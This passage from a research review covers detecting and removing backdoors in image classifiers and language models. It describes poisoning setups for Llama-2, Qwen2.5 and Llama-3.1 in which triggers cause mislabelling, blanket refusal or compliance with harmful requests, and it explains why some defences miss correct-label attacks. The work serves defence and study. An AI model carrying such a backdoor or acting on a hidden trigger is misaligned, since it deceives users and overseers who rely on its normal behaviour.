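| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |

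Two of the five entries identified all four triggers. "Boxing gloves" is an instructive mistake because a normal ImageNet model could well associate gloves with punching bags. Without a comparison, an auditor can't easily tell a planted association from one the model learned from ordinary photographs.

TextCAVs makes that comparison directly. It trains a linear map from CLIP's text vectors to the audited model's activations, which turns a word into a direction in that model. The dot product of this direction with the gradient of a class score measures how sensitive the class is to the word. The method then ranks words by how much more sensitive the class is in the suspect model than in a clean one. Suppose the class "punching bag" has a sensitivity to "boxing gloves" of 0.9 in both models, and a sensitivity to "potted plant" of 0.5 in the suspect model and 0.1 in the clean one. The difference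 is 0 for "boxing gloves" and 0.4 for "potted plant", so "potted plant" ranks first.

RFLA-Gen2 also used a clean model to see which classes the backdoor had made the suspect model confuse. Both fully successful entries therefore used a clean model, which auditors do not always have. An auditor who knows which public model the supplier fine-tuned, and trusts that model, could use the same approach.

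### Applying these tests to ViTs

These tools don't depend on convolution. Feature synthesis needs gradients, TextCAVs needs activations and gradients, and a ViT provides both. *TextCAVs* (2024) uses a ViT to produce the text directions, though the model it audits is a ResNet-50.

However, the success rates may not carry over. On the BadViT model, Neural Cleanse found a tiny pattern for the wrong class, so a search can succeed without finding the attacker's trigger. The style results also suggest that distributed triggers could be hard to identify. WaNet's warp covers the whole image, as a style does, but is much harder to see, so people are unlikely to recognise it in a generated picture. Karayalçin and colleagues' weight scan may work better on such triggers, since it detected WaNet without any images.

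In most ViT studies of spurious features, the researchers knew more about the flaws beforehand than the competition's entrants did. Kim and colleagues, for example, removed sparse features from classes that they already knew had misleading cues. But even the competition measured only how often entrants identified triggers that they knew existed. A stricter test would mix clean and faulty ViTs, withhold the target classes and count how often auditors reported a flaw in a clean model.

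### Defences that don't look for the flaw

An operator may not need to discover a backdoor to remove it. Fine-tuning and pruning, both standard defences in *BackdoorBench*, can run without knowledge of the trigger or the target class. Interpretability methods need to outperform these defences given the same information.

How well general defences work on ViTs depends on the method. Pruning methods that look for unusual channels don't carry over directly. But Doan and colleagues' patch processing usually worked better on ViTs than on convolutional networks, as did covering the hottest spot in a heatmap. Fine-tuning left Choudhary and colleagues' backdoor largely intact on ViT-Small, but their attacker edited the weights directly, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary poisoning.

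The fairest comparison for Karayalçin and colleagues' trigger direction would be a defence that is also given the trigger, such as fine-tuning on correctly labelled images that contain it. In Abad and colleagues' convolutional networks, this fine-tuning usually reduced the original trigger's success rate to about chance. If it did the same in ViTs, the direction would still explain how the backdoor works, but it might not offer a better repair.

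### Attention heads behind language-model backdoors

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) searched for the attention heads behind backdoors in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. One backdoor made the model label world news as sport, another made it refuse every request, and a third made it comply with harmful requests.

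For every head, they averaged the output over prompts that contained the trigger. They then inserted this average, $\bar{a}$, in place of the head's normal output $a$ on a clean prompt $x$, and measured how much more likely the backdoor's answer $y'$ became:

$$\mathrm{CIE} = P(y' \mid x,\, a = \bar{a})^{1/|y'|} - P(y' \mid x)^{1/|y'|}$$

Here $|y'|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and the exponent turns the answer's probability into a typical probability per token. If the probability of a two-token answer rises from 0.01 to 0.09, the head scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The researchers then set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) as a percentage.

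| Model | Backdoor | No heads removed | 16 removed | 32 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Wrong news label | 100.0 | 29.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2 | Refusal | 100.0 | 98.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama-2 | Harmful compliance | 75.8 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | Wrong news label | 91.9 | 59.7 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5 | Refusal | 100.0 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | Harmful compliance | 78.9 | 66.8 | 54.3 |

According to the abstract, removing about 3% of heads reduces ASR by over 90%. Removing 32 heads, about 3% of the total, achieves this in only two of the six cases, both on Llama-2. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues), the ICML 2026 version of the work, repeats the claim in its abstract.

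Their second intervention gives better evidence that the chosen heads matter. They summed the 32 heads' average outputs and subtracted the sum from the residual stream at one layer. At the best layer, ASR fell below 5% for all three Llama-2 backdoors but stayed at 25% and 56% for two of the Qwen2.5 backdoors. Vectors built from random heads lowered ASR by at most about 10 points.

ASR can also make such repairs look better than they are. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the refusal experiments and finds that the original test counted only one exact sentence as a successful attack. With 32 heads removed, Llama-2 gave that sentence about 65% of the time but still refused about 99% of the time, often by writing "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". Removing heads made answers to ordinary prompts worse. Subtracting the vector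 seemed to remove 95% of the backdoor's effect on Llama-2 and 75% on Qwen2.5, but the figures were 46% and 28% when measured by how many good answers returned. In image classification, measuring recovered accuracy reveals the same problem.

The number of heads that seem responsible depends on how researchers remove them. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) replaces a head's attention weights with uniform ones, so the head still passes on information but can't select which information to pass on. Doing this to single heads in critical layers lowered ASR by 38.2% to 60.2%. When Yu and colleagues zeroed their highest-scoring head, ASR fell by 15 points at most.

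Attention heads that carry a trigger may also serve normal functions. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studies models in which a trigger changes the output language. The heads that process the trigger overlap with those that normally encode the output language, with a Jaccard index (heads in both groups divided by heads in either) of 0.18 to 0.43. Removing the trigger's heads to repair the model could therefore damage its normal control of the output language.

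Some language-model methods need less prior knowledge. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a backdoored model's attention heads become unusually similar when it processes a trigger. They say their detector works without prior knowledge of the trigger, but it seems to need an input that contains the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that some heads shift their attention to the trigger's tokens, so an auditor with only clean text would see neither signal.

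### Why defences work on some backdoors and not others

Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to study why a defence can succeed against one attack and fail against another. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR, in per cent) on Llama-3.1-8B after four existing defences. The attacks gave the poisoned examples either wrong or correct labels.

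| Defence | Wrong labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3 | 90.2 |
| CRoW | 15.6 | 90.6 |
| RepGuard | 91.7 | 30.6 |
| DeCE | 59.9 | 63.3 |

Zeng and colleagues ran a clean model and a poisoned model on the same inputs with and without the trigger. Let $g$ be the score of the attacker's class minus the score of the true class. The part of the change that requires both the poisoned weights and the trigger is

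$$I = (g_{\text{poisoned, trigger}} - g_{\text{poisoned, no trigger}}) - (g_{\text{clean, trigger}} - g_{\text{clean, no trigger}})$$

Suppose the trigger raises $g$ from −9 to 10 in the poisoned model and from −10 to −9.5 in the clean model. Then $I$ = 19 − 0.5 = 18.5. In three attacks with wrong labels on Gemma-2-9B, $I$ made up at least 86.6% of the total shift.

With wrong labels, 47% of the SAE features that contributed most to the shift were active mainly when the poisoned model processed a trigger. With correct labels, the largest group, at 46%, was "mixed" features, which were also active in normal use. Features active mainly on triggers were the most common type in all 27 settings with wrong labels, and mixed features were the most common in all 27 with correct labels.

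This could explain why a defence that looks for a separate backdoor component fails when the labels are correct. But the evidence is only a correlation, and "mixed" is also the default category for features that fit none of the others. The analysis requires the trigger, the target class and a clean model.

The repair they propose requires neither the trigger nor the target class. It compares each feature's average activation on suspect inputs with its average on a small set of clean ones:

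$$s_i = \frac{\left|\mu_i^{\text{suspect}} - \mu_i^{\text{clean}}\right|}{\sigma_i^{\text{clean}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $\sigma_i^{\text{clean}}$ is the feature's standard deviation on clean inputs, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method replaces the values of the highest-scoring features with their values in a reference model. With the original pretrained model as the reference, ASR fell to 15.2% or less on two text-classification datasets and to 28.2% or less on a safety dataset.

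The score could be much less useful if few suspect inputs contain a trigger. In the poisoned model, one feature averaged 0.4 on clean inputs and 14.1 on triggered ones. The suspect and clean averages would differ by 13.7 if every suspect input had the trigger, but by only about 0.014 if one in 1,000 did. Ordinary variation between inputs could easily hide a difference that small.

Zeng and colleagues also report the lowest attack success rate (ASR) they could reach without losing much clean accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure ASR, so couldn't choose the settings this way. The comparison with other defences also needs checking, because the three language models' ASRs before any defence are identical to each other in each of the 18 settings, and several of Llama's figures differ from those in the tests of the new method.

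*LLM Forensics* gives a further reason to test what a feature does. Its SAEs come from language models that continue English text in French when a trigger is present. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the main SAE training data, yet the best feature detected the trigger with an F1 score of 0.946 (1 means no missed triggers and no false alarms). Strengthening a feature made 95% of ordinary English prompts continue in French. A different kind of SAE, with 1% triggered training data, reached a perfect F1 score, but its features produced French only 2% of the time. An auditor could use such a feature to detect the known trigger, but not to repair the model.

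This result also shows that an SAE can learn a usable feature for a rare trigger, at least in a language model, if the SAE's training data contain that trigger.

### What carries over to images

Some of these experiments are easier with images, because adding a sticker to a photograph leaves every other patch in place, while inserting a word into a sentence moves all the words after it. Researchers can therefore compare clean and triggered image activations token by token. They could run both Yu and colleagues' substitution of head outputs and Zeng and colleagues' four-way comparison on the *BackdoorBench* ViTs, adding a clean ViT for the second. Three per cent of ViT-B/16's 144 heads would be only about four, so they could also test small combinations of heads.

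Naming what these methods find is harder. A language model feature often responds to particular words, which suggest a label, but someone has to interpret the image patches that a ViT feature responds to. TextCAVs can supply names, but only from a list of concepts that a language model wrote, starting from ImageNet's classes. Such a list could easily include "fork", but not a slight warp or a change in rounding errors.

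Attacks with wrong labels and attacks with correct labels are also worth comparing in ViTs. Attacks such as BadNets and WaNet normally change the labels, and removing the trigger direction made some of the attacked models worse at recognizing the target class. If attacks with correct labels rely even more on features the model uses for normal inputs, as they seem to in language models, removing the trigger direction could do more damage.
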